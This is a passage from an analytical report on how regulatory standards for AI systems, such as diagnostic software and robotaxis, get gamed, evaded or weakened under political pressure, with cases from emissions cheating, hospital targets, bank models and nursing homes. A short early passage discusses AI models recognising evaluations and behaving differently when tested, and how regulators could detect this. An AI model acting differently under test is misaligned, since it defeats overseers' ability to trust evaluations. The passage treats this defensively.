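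The American remedy after 1998 was weaker. The EPA added limits that applied during ordinary driving, but only at certain speeds, loads and temperatures. When the agency reviewed these limits for its 2022 truck rule, it found that less than 10% of typical driving data counted towards them, so most real driving was still not covered.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced AI models often recognise evaluations. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. The finding also does not imply that software for grading retinal photographs or detecting pedestrians can reason about whether someone is testing it.

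However, a system can behave differently in a test without being able to reason, as Volkswagen's cars did. A developer can program it to do so, or a neural network can learn to respond differently to a test track if the track always looks different from a street. Medical, financial and driving systems built on general language models are at greater risk because they may inherit the ability to recognise a test. A regulator can look for this behaviour by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, or by adding unannounced test cases to the normal workload.

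### Choosing what is counted

The star ratings that the government introduced in 2001 gave English hospitals and ambulance services strong reasons to choose their cases carefully. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that some services classed under 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening while others classed over 50%, and that the rules left it unclear when the clock started. Some hospitals also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within the four-hour target for emergency departments.

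California's disengagement reports have similar problems. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far they drove and how often a person had to take over because the technology failed or safety required it. Each company decides which takeovers meet that description. Journalists and investors used miles per disengagement to rank companies, although the DMV never set a pass mark.

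For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,219. Because Baidu reported only six, its true average could have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so its lead could easily have been luck. The companies had also driven on different roads and may have counted different events as disengagements. Waymo and Cruise criticised the measure.

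A company could improve its figure by testing on easy streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, though waiting longer would make testing more dangerous. The reports cover only testing, so they leave out a company's commercial driverless trips. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the reports with more specific data, including system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Those events are easier to define, and the car's records can confirm many of them.

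The equivalent in medical AI is a narrow validation set, one drawn from too few hospitals or kinds of patient. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its area under the curve was 0.93 on new images from those two systems, but 0.82 on images from another system. About a third of patients at one of the original systems had pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other, and a network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. The pneumonia network could therefore get many answers right by recognising the hospital system.

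Developers can do this unintentionally, because data from one or two hospitals are cheaper to get. In 2021, Wu and colleagues reported that the public summaries of 93 out of 130 FDA-cleared AI devices mentioned no evaluation at more than one site. Outside tests of Epic's sepsis model and the seven retinopathy systems exposed weak performance, but only after hospitals had started using the products. A regulator could ask for data from an unfamiliar hospital before approval.

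### Shifting harm to what nobody measures

A company can meet a target honestly and still make people less safe in some other way. American regulators first tested airbags with crash dummies the size of an average man. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes how airbags that passed these tests put children and smaller adults at greater risk. It also describes early child-resistant medicine bottles that were so hard to open that frustrated adults left them open, which increased the danger of poisoning.

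In both cases, regulators widened the test, adding dummies of different sizes for airbags and requiring that adults be able to open the bottles. Deaths caused by airbags fell sharply. The American road safety regulator attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags in low-speed crashes, nearly 90% of them in vehicles made before 1998. However, much of the improvement came before the new dummy tests, after the regulator allowed makers to use less forceful airbags.

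One English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to Bevan and Hood, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. Staff had recorded evidence of the harm in clinical incident reports, which covered all patients, but the hospital's rating did not include those reports.

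AI thresholds can tempt companies in the same way. Software can detect every case of a disease by classifying every patient as ill, so a regulator that sets a minimum sensitivity also needs to set a minimum specificity. A robotaxi company can reduce collisions by programming its cars to stop in any uncertain situation. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that stopped robotaxis had repeatedly obstructed its crews, a harm that crash rates don't measure.

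Every added measure costs money and gives companies another number to manage. Regulators cannot list every possible harm in advance, so they also need a way to learn about unexpected ones, such as through complaints from firefighters or incident reports from nurses.

### Misreporting

When a company supplies the figures that decide its own approval, it may change them. In a third of English ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that somebody had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Graphs of these times showed a suspicious spike at the target. National auditors found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. A later spot check of 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

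In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with in that time.

The targets may still have done more good than harm. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Comparing England with Scotland, Propper and colleagues (2010) concluded that the targets had genuinely shortened waits without harming the less closely monitored care they examined. Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but add random checks, systematic data audits and visits by inspectors. At the time, the government was moving towards self-assessment and fewer visits, so the English experience does not show how well these remedies would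 have worked.

Banks can change the result without altering any records, because their own models produce the figures. In 2007 Germany began letting large banks use their own estimates of default risk to set their capital requirements. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same firm could borrow from one bank whose estimate affected that bank's capital requirement and from another whose estimate did not.

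*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' estimates of the same firm's probability of default in the same year. The estimates were typically 22–29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold, for example 0.71–0.78% instead of 1%. Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, since they charged higher interest on them. The underestimates were also worst at banks with the most to gain, such as those with little spare capital. But banks did not lower their existing estimates when a loan moved to the new system, so an auditor looking for altered records would have found none. The underestimates were mostly in newly issued loans, which suggests that the models became less accurate once they determined how much capital banks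 had to hold, as Goodhart's law predicts.

A bank's estimate of its possible trading losses can be checked more quickly, against the actual result the next day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions (days when losses exceed the bank's estimate) a quarter, and the average was 0.54. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Because they compared banks within the same quarter, a general market shock cannot explain this, although some banks' models may have been less accurate during the financial crisis.

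The design of the penalty apparently gave banks more reason to understate their risk. A bank that does so can hold less capital immediately and faces a penalty only if enough exceptions follow, by which time it may be able to raise capital more cheaply. Banks that had just crossed the threshold of five exceptions a year, where the penalties begin, had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that these banks had already suffered much of the harm from crossing the threshold, so they had less to lose by continuing to understate their risk.

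An automatic penalty can also punish bad luck. JP Morgan had to hold more capital after a run of exceptions in 2025, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Bankers blamed the exceptions on market volatility caused by tariffs.

Inspection has had more measurable results. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank investigated internal models at 65 banks and raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with those models, which are used to set capital requirements, by about 12%, or €275 billion. The newest international rules also prevent a bank from using its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. This floor limits what a bank can gain even from undetected gaming, but countries are still phasing it in.

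Fines for cheating have often been too small to deter it. In 1998, the truck-engine makers paid $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine, although they also had to fund environmental projects and meet stricter standards early. Cummins, one of those companies, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in pickup trucks and had to recall more than 600,000 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024). The EPA found the devices through tests it had introduced after the Volkswagen scandal. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing, but the trucks were from model years 2013 to 2019, so neither the 1998 settlement nor Volkswagen's $14.7 billion settlement seems to have prevented the problem.

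Losing permission to operate can cost a company far more than a fine. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. It later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, but by then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

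## Can compliance with a principle be audited, and how is it evaded?

A company that wants to evade a principle has no number to manipulate, so it has to convince an assessor that it complies. That is easier if the assessor is careless, depends on the company for work, or cannot prove that anything is wrong. Even two good assessors might reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Regulators can measure how often this happens by sending two teams to inspect the same place, and some of the best evidence comes from nursing homes.

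### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, covering matters such as privacy, dignity and a "homelike environment". American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors checked over a thousand once state rules were included. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared how consistently inspectors applied each set. They had expected the Australian standards to do badly.

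In a sample of about 50 Australian homes, an experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team of two or three, without conferring. The nurse and the team then each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They gave the same rating on the standard for a homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency.

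The American studies found much less agreement.

| American study | Homes | Time between visits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the deficiencies that either cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies that either cited |

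These percentages understate how often the American inspectors agreed, because they leave out every standard that both teams passed. The Wisconsin teams cited 437 deficiencies in all, so they disagreed about 20 times per home. With around 500 standards to rate, they would have agreed on 96% of them.

The comparison is fairer if the Australian figure is calculated in the American way. The average home in the Australian study met 18 of the 31 standards. If the raters agreed on 88% of all standards, both would have found roughly three-quarters of the failures that either found. That is far above 8%, but much closer to the 58% from New York and Massachusetts, where the two teams also visited together. The Australian advantage is probably real but smaller than it first appears. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that all the samples were small and that a long list of standards gives inspectors more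 ways to record the same problem.

### Why the shorter list worked

An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards, list the evidence for and against each, and go back if something was missing. Nobody could do this for hundreds of standards. American inspectors usually decided that something was wrong, searched for a regulation to cite, and marked the rest as met without discussion. Because the regulations overlapped, an inspector could choose a minor or a serious citation for the same problem. The detailed rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had wanted to give them less.

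American inspectors also had to follow detailed instructions for collecting evidence, and managers learned to exploit them. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Until 1990 inspectors had to select residents at random. Some cheated by adding a resident who had complained, while others ignored visible neglect because the neglected resident was not in the sample. Australian inspectors followed up whatever looked wrong.

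Asking nursing home residents for their views made vague standards easier to apply. Inspectors who may never agree on what good food is can usually agree on whether the residents like it. Training also helped. Among Australian directors of nursing, 93% had taken a course on the standards, and their ratings of their own homes matched the inspectors' 92% of the time on average. However, Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors in different states applied the standards differently.

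AI regulators would have only some of these advantages. Driving examiners are trained in a common way, as nurses are, and an inspector can ask hospital staff how a diagnostic system affects their work. But reviewers of a neural network's safety case have less shared practice to draw on, and pedestrians cannot tell them whether a vehicle's perception system is sound.

### Consistent but wrong

Inspectors can agree with one another and still be wrong if they all use the same flawed method. To check that residents controlled their own money, Australian inspectors asked managers to explain the system, looked at some documents, and asked residents and visitors about problems. A full audit might have found fraud that every inspector missed. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the Australian visits did not detect.

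Consistent judgments among reviewers are not enough to certify a driverless car. If every reviewer reads the developer's summary and none examines the raw test data, they may all approve a dangerous system.

Australia's later experience supports this concern. By 2016 the country had replaced the 31 standards with 44 "expected outcomes". That year Oakden, a South Australian home for older people with mental illness, passed all 44. In 2017 the state's chief psychiatrist reported serious neglect and mistreatment there. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) used the word "ritualism" for following the procedures of regulation while losing sight of its purpose.

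### What executives do with a vague standard

Accounting researchers have tested whether vague standards encourage companies to present their finances too favorably. American rules once treated a lease as a purchase if it covered at least 75% of an asset's useful life, so a company could keep the debt off its balance sheet by signing a lease for 74%.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. Those given a less precise standard agreed with one another more and were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) restrained executives under the more precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one.

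Executives may be more careful when they cannot defend a decision by citing a specific rule, because a jury may be harsher on them if they are sued. Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence (2011), in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, found that jurors judged auditors more harshly if the auditors had relied on a principles-based standard, partly because of hindsight.

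Other experiments are less encouraging. Jamal and Tan (2010) found that principles improved financial managers' lease reporting only when the auditor cared about the principle rather than the letter of the rules. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) found that tax advisers interpreted a vague standard loosely to favour their clients. When the standard was numerical and stricter, they interpreted the evidence loosely instead.

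There is also some evidence from real accounts. Folsom and colleagues (2017) found that American companies whose accounts depended more on principles reported more informative earnings, although such companies may differ in other ways. Overall, vague standards seem to produce restraint when somebody credible is likely to question the decision, so an AI developer that expects no such questions has less reason to hold back.

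### Measuring agreement between AI assessors

Experience with conventional safety cases suggests that assessors may disagree. British safety law commonly requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, a paper from a British engineering body, reports that different inspectors have reached different conclusions about the same installation, and that operators who ask what the law requires are sometimes told that only a court can decide. The paper reports practitioners' experience, so it does not show how common these problems are. *Safety Cases* (2020), by specialists in the method, discusses how well safety cases work in practice and which research methods could measure this.

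A regulator could measure agreement on AI safety cases by giving the same documents to two teams that do not confer. It should correct for agreement by chance, which Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often the teams agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as its actual verdicts. A high rate of agreement means little when nearly every case passes, because the teams would often agree by chance. If each team approves 90% of safety cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33. If each approved half the cases, 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

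The regulator could also plant known flaws in a practice safety case, such as a simulation that leaves out rain, and count how many each team finds. This would reveal errors that the teams share, which kappa cannot detect.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier, and a recent safety case should have identified it.

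BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

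The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a finding reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that they therefore searched old documents for proof of safety instead of looking for gaps. It adds that the ministry and QinetiQ failed to ask intelligent questions.

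*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint presentation, although about 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had taken no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment where the fire started.

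Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention, and auditors checked the process rather than the argument. Large diagrams linking claims to evidence made weak arguments look rigorous. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases.

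An AI developer could make the same mistakes with a claim such as "we have mitigated all identified hazards". Some logged mitigations may be only partial, and the claim does not cover hazards that nobody identified. A reviewer can test the claim by asking for the strongest case against approval, or asking the company's remote operators what worries them.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", keeping them short, and having operators and maintenance staff help write them. He still considers safety cases invaluable. Wilkinson, replying to a critic of safety cases, argues that detailed rules could never have kept up with changes in offshore oil technology, and that Britain adopted safety cases for that industry because such rules alone had not been enough. The Nimrod had no independent regulator, since the ministry owned the aircraft, operated it and accepted its safety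 case. The failure of that safety case is therefore stronger evidence against letting an organisation approve its own safety case than against safety cases in general.

### Assessors who need the work

An assessor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, including aviation and medical software, to decide who should audit the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It recommends that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could examine the company's governance and security under public oversight.

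How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect the accuracy of their reports. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of factories. Their auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced their emissions.

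The Gujarat auditors only had to report a measurement, and repeating the measurement could expose a lie. An auditor who calls a driverless car's remaining risk "reasonable" is much harder to prove wrong, so auditors' independence probably matters more for principles than for numerical thresholds.

### When vagueness defeats enforcement

Principles can help a regulator punish conduct that it did not foresee. In 2004 Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time, had no detailed rule against this, but it penalised the bank for breaching two principles, one on acting with due care and one on controlling risks. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Julia Black, 2008) uses the case to illustrate this advantage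 of principles.

The penalty was a £4 million fine plus repayment of the £9.96 million profit. A company considering a similar trade would lose £4 million if the regulator acted and gain £9.96 million if it did not. The trade would be profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty was above 71%. This ignores legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, but it shows why a vague principle needs a penalty much larger than the profit, since the company may hope to escape detection and also to win the argument about what the principle means.

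That argument is hardest to win against an unwilling company. An inspector with a detailed rule can say how wide a fire door must be, but one with a principle has to explain why the company's arrangements do not amount to a "safe system of work", and the company can offer another interpretation. It may also complain that the regulator is punishing it retrospectively, particularly if the regulator has accepted the same practice for years.

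### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. It could not replace this funding when the markets froze in August 2007, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in early 2008.

The FSA had promoted principles-based regulation for years, so Northern Rock's failure damaged the reputation of the approach. But the FSA's handbook also contained several thousand pages of rules and guidance, and much of the evidence points to poor supervision. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, a panel at the regulator had decided about 18 months before the rescue that the bank needed only the lightest supervision. The panel extended the time between major reviews from two years to three.

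The FSA's internal auditors later found that too few people had supervised Northern Rock and that key meetings had gone unrecorded (*FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*). Supervisors had also failed to press managers about the weakness of the bank's business model as markets changed, according to The Independent. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) notes that supervision was meant to be "close and continuous" but was "remote and ad hoc" in practice.

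The FSA's board blamed the execution and reaffirmed its support for principles, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision*. The board had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Black gives a better reason to accept much of it. While it supervised banks lightly, the FSA was using one principle, that firms must treat customers fairly, to supervise retail sales closely. It examined products from their design to after-sales service and required firms to use mystery shoppers. Principles therefore did not force the FSA to supervise banks lightly, and Black suggests that the problem may have been that the FSA was not principles-based enough.

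However, the regulator's philosophy also contributed. Under political pressure to keep regulation light, the FSA trusted senior managers to make sensible decisions and checked their procedures rather than the business itself. Under its principles, supervisors could decide whether to ask how long the bank could survive without new borrowing.

The numerical rules of the time did not protect Northern Rock either. In June 2007 the FSA allowed the bank to use its own risk models, which lowered its capital requirement, and the bank then raised its dividend. After the crisis, international regulators added a rule that banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, which would have addressed the danger to Northern Rock more directly.

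Weak supervision seems the better explanation of the regulator's failure, though it may not explain Northern Rock's collapse. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, called the supervision unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

### Black's seven paradoxes

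Black argues that principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters promise, sometimes in the same regime.

| Subject | What principles promise | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | General wording that suits new cases | The regulator adopts a precise meaning that outsiders may not know |
| Communication | A clear statement of purpose | Guidance accumulates, and lawyers read it differently from regulators |
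| Compliance | Freedom to choose a method | Firms play safe or copy one another |
| Enforcement | Power to act against unforeseen conduct | Too little makes the principles empty, and too much makes firms demand detailed rules |
| Internal management | A larger role for compliance staff | Weak compliance departments cannot cope |
| Ethics | Attention to what is right | Firms calculate whether they can get away with it |
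| Trust | A better relationship between regulator and firm | The principles cannot work until that trust exists |

The compliance paradox follows from uncertainty. A firm that does not know what the regulator will accept may do more than the principle requires, or buy the same system as its competitors from the same consultants. The Hazards Forum similarly describes over-compliance as rational when the operator bears the consequences of any misjudgement. Caution is welcome when it stops an executive from hiding debts. But if a regulator approves one driverless-car company's safety case and other companies copy its structure, they may all overlook the same hazard.

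Black based the paradoxes mainly on the FSA's experience and earlier research, and did not measure how often they occur. Black also points out that detailed rules can lead to the same paradoxes. For example, a company can calculate its chances of getting away with breaking a speed limit as easily as with breaking a principle.

The paradox of trust is the hardest to resolve. The regulator relies on companies to interpret the principle honestly, and companies rely on the regulator not to punish reasonable interpretations later. After the financial crisis, the FSA became much less trusting. Sants said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black thinks this loss of trust could be fatal to principles-based regulation as the FSA had practised it.

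That may be too pessimistic, because independent evidence can reduce the need for trust. Australian inspectors could ask residents whether they were content rather than rely on a manager's word. Similarly, a regulator that can read a robotaxi's records depends less on the company's account of a crash, though it still needs the company to disclose problems that no record shows.

### Staff, data and sanctions

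Principles have worked best where inspectors understood the work, could observe it directly, and could make a company change. In Australia, inspectors were free to follow up whatever they found, and they returned repeatedly to nursing homes that worried them. After Northern Rock failed, the FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%. It also began interviewing candidates for senior posts at financial firms, and rejected 25 people after 332 interviews. These examples are not controlled tests, so we can't tell from them how much each condition contributed.

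Expertise may be the hardest condition to meet for AI. Stein and colleagues offer a rough first estimate that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. A regulator with only a few specialists would probably have to accept much of a developer's argument without checking it.

Those specialists also need more than the finished safety case. To check a claim that a car detects pedestrians at night, they would need the results of both failed and successful tests, the records of near misses, and ideally a copy of the system to test themselves. Without this evidence, they can judge whether the argument is coherent but not whether the claim is true.

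Sanctions need to deter evasion without making companies hide their mistakes. *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation* (Healy and Braithwaite, 2006) recommends starting with persuasion, escalating if it fails, and easing off once the company complies. A regulator that found a gap in a robotaxi company's safety case might first ask for more tests, then ban driving at night, and finally suspend the service. In 2010 the FSA announced a framework under which fines could reach 20% of a firm's revenue from the business concerned, which would make a gamble like the one in the Citigroup example much less attractive.

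A sanction is also hard to defend on appeal if the inspector can offer only an overall impression. Australian nursing home inspectors had to record the good and bad evidence for each of the 31 standards, and a review panel saw these worksheets whenever a home appealed against enforcement. An AI regulator could require the same record for each claim in a safety case, so that a company refused approval, or members of the public who object to an approval, could challenge the reasons for the decision.

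## What does political pressure do to each kind of standard?

A company that dislikes a standard can lobby to change it instead of gaming or evading it. Politicians may also want a change, because they have promised less regulation or because a crash has alarmed voters. There are two opposite predictions about which kind of standard withstands this pressure better.

One prediction is that a numerical limit protects safety because people can see when it is loosened. If a regulator raises a crash-rate limit from 2 to 3 per million miles, the change is obvious, and opponents can ask a court to examine the reasons. They have much less to challenge if the regulator starts accepting weaker safety cases under an unchanged principle. The rival prediction is that a number gives lobbyists a single target. They can campaign to raise the limit from 2 to 3, but a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" gives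 them nothing so specific to attack, so it may survive a change of government.

### What would count as evidence?

American courts protect binding rules from sudden changes, but they do much less about weak enforcement. In 1981 NHTSA cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified its decision, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. In 1985, in a case brought by death row prisoners who wanted the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, the Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

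A standard's protection from political pressure depends on its legal form as well as its precision. A principle in a binding regulation has this protection, while a number in informal guidance may not. Researchers who compare numerical and principle-based standards without accounting for legal form could therefore mistake its effect for the effect of having a number.

A fair test would follow many standards of both kinds, with similar legal status, through several changes of government. It would record how often officials weakened each one, how soon outsiders noticed, and how often a court or legislature reversed the change. The hardest changes to detect would be those where officials relaxed a principle without rewriting it. To find them, a researcher could ask inspectors to judge the same past applications before and after an election. If a safety case that failed under one government passed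 under the next, the principle would have changed in practice. Without such studies, the evidence comes from individual cases.

### A two-year delay for automatic braking

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to react. By September 2029, most new cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

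Carmakers soon asked the agency to reconsider. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but denied their other requests. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Three days later the new administration froze pending regulations, and in February the court agreed to pause the case while the government reconsidered.

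On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The old deadlines stand until the agency adopts a final rule, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

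NHTSA's official reason is that the technology has progressed less than expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 car models could not consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason could cause a crash.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. It points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking, and that the government is meanwhile speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which depend on the same technology. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all their light vehicles.

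Neither fact refutes NHTSA's argument, because a car can have automatic braking and still fail at 62 miles per hour or in the dark. Results for each model would be more useful, but NHTSA's announcement doesn't include any. If several ordinary cars already pass, the case for waiting until 2031 is much weaker than if none do.

A two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths if NHTSA's original estimate is right and carmakers don't improve their systems until the law requires it. The number is probably lower, because carmakers are already making improvements. But companies that expect a delay have less reason to hurry, and the government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing one.

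The carmakers' campaign fits the prediction that numerical thresholds attract lobbying, but so far the government has proposed to move the date and has left the 62-mile-per-hour requirement in place. Opponents of the change know exactly what they would lose, and they can comment on the proposal now and challenge it in court later.

### Zoox asks for an exemption, and Tesla does not

A regulator can also keep a rule for everyone else and excuse one company. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a two-year exemption that lets it commercially deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year without the manual controls that federal standards require. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the agency considers many required features, such as pedals and mirrors, unnecessary when nobody drives.

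American law requires NHTSA to invite comments before granting such an exemption, so the arguments are public. Cyclists, road safety organisations and disability rights groups supported Zoox, while transport unions objected. Reason itself raises concerns about favouritism, because NHTSA plans to let its oversight "evolve as Zoox's technology advances", which could suit Zoox better than its competitors.

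Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard. The company began a commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to examine how far the certification relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. A precise rule gives little protection if a company can decide for itself that the rule does not cover its product. The public could read and respond to Zoox's arguments before the exemption, whereas Tesla's cars were carrying passengers before NHTSA had finished examining Tesla's reasoning.

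In June 2026 the US government proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that only software can drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance, according to Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*. This may not matter much for safety, because dropping a required part while keeping the required result is quite different from letting cars take longer to stop. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head would "absolutely" consider the same change for steering wheels.

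How well the vehicles drive matters more, but no federal standard covers it yet. The exemption could help provide evidence. If 2,500 Zoox vehicles each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles. Measured against human crash rates in Waymo's cities, the fleet would probably need only about three months to show that it was safer than human drivers if it cut serious-injury crashes by 80%. Outsiders could check this only if Zoox published its mileage.

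### Europe postpones its principles

Principle-based standards can still come under political pressure, because companies can lobby to delay them. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are mostly broad principles, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the European Commission proposed a delay.

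The Commission's main reason for proposing the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards explaining how to comply. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move duties for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. More than 120 civil society groups had opposed the Commission's wider package, which they saw as a retreat from protecting people's rights.

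The breadth of the principles contributed to the delay. Companies could reasonably say that they did not know what level of accuracy was appropriate, because the standards meant to define it were missing. A numerical accuracy threshold in the Act would have avoided this particular problem, although no single figure could suit both a credit model and a cancer detector.

The delay was easy to see because the Commission published its proposal and elected politicians debated it. The drafting of technical standards is much harder to follow. Specialists, many of them company employees, negotiate the details in committees, and outsiders usually cannot read the drafts for free. A company could secure a weaker test in these committees without any change to the Act.

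### Reading the same law differently

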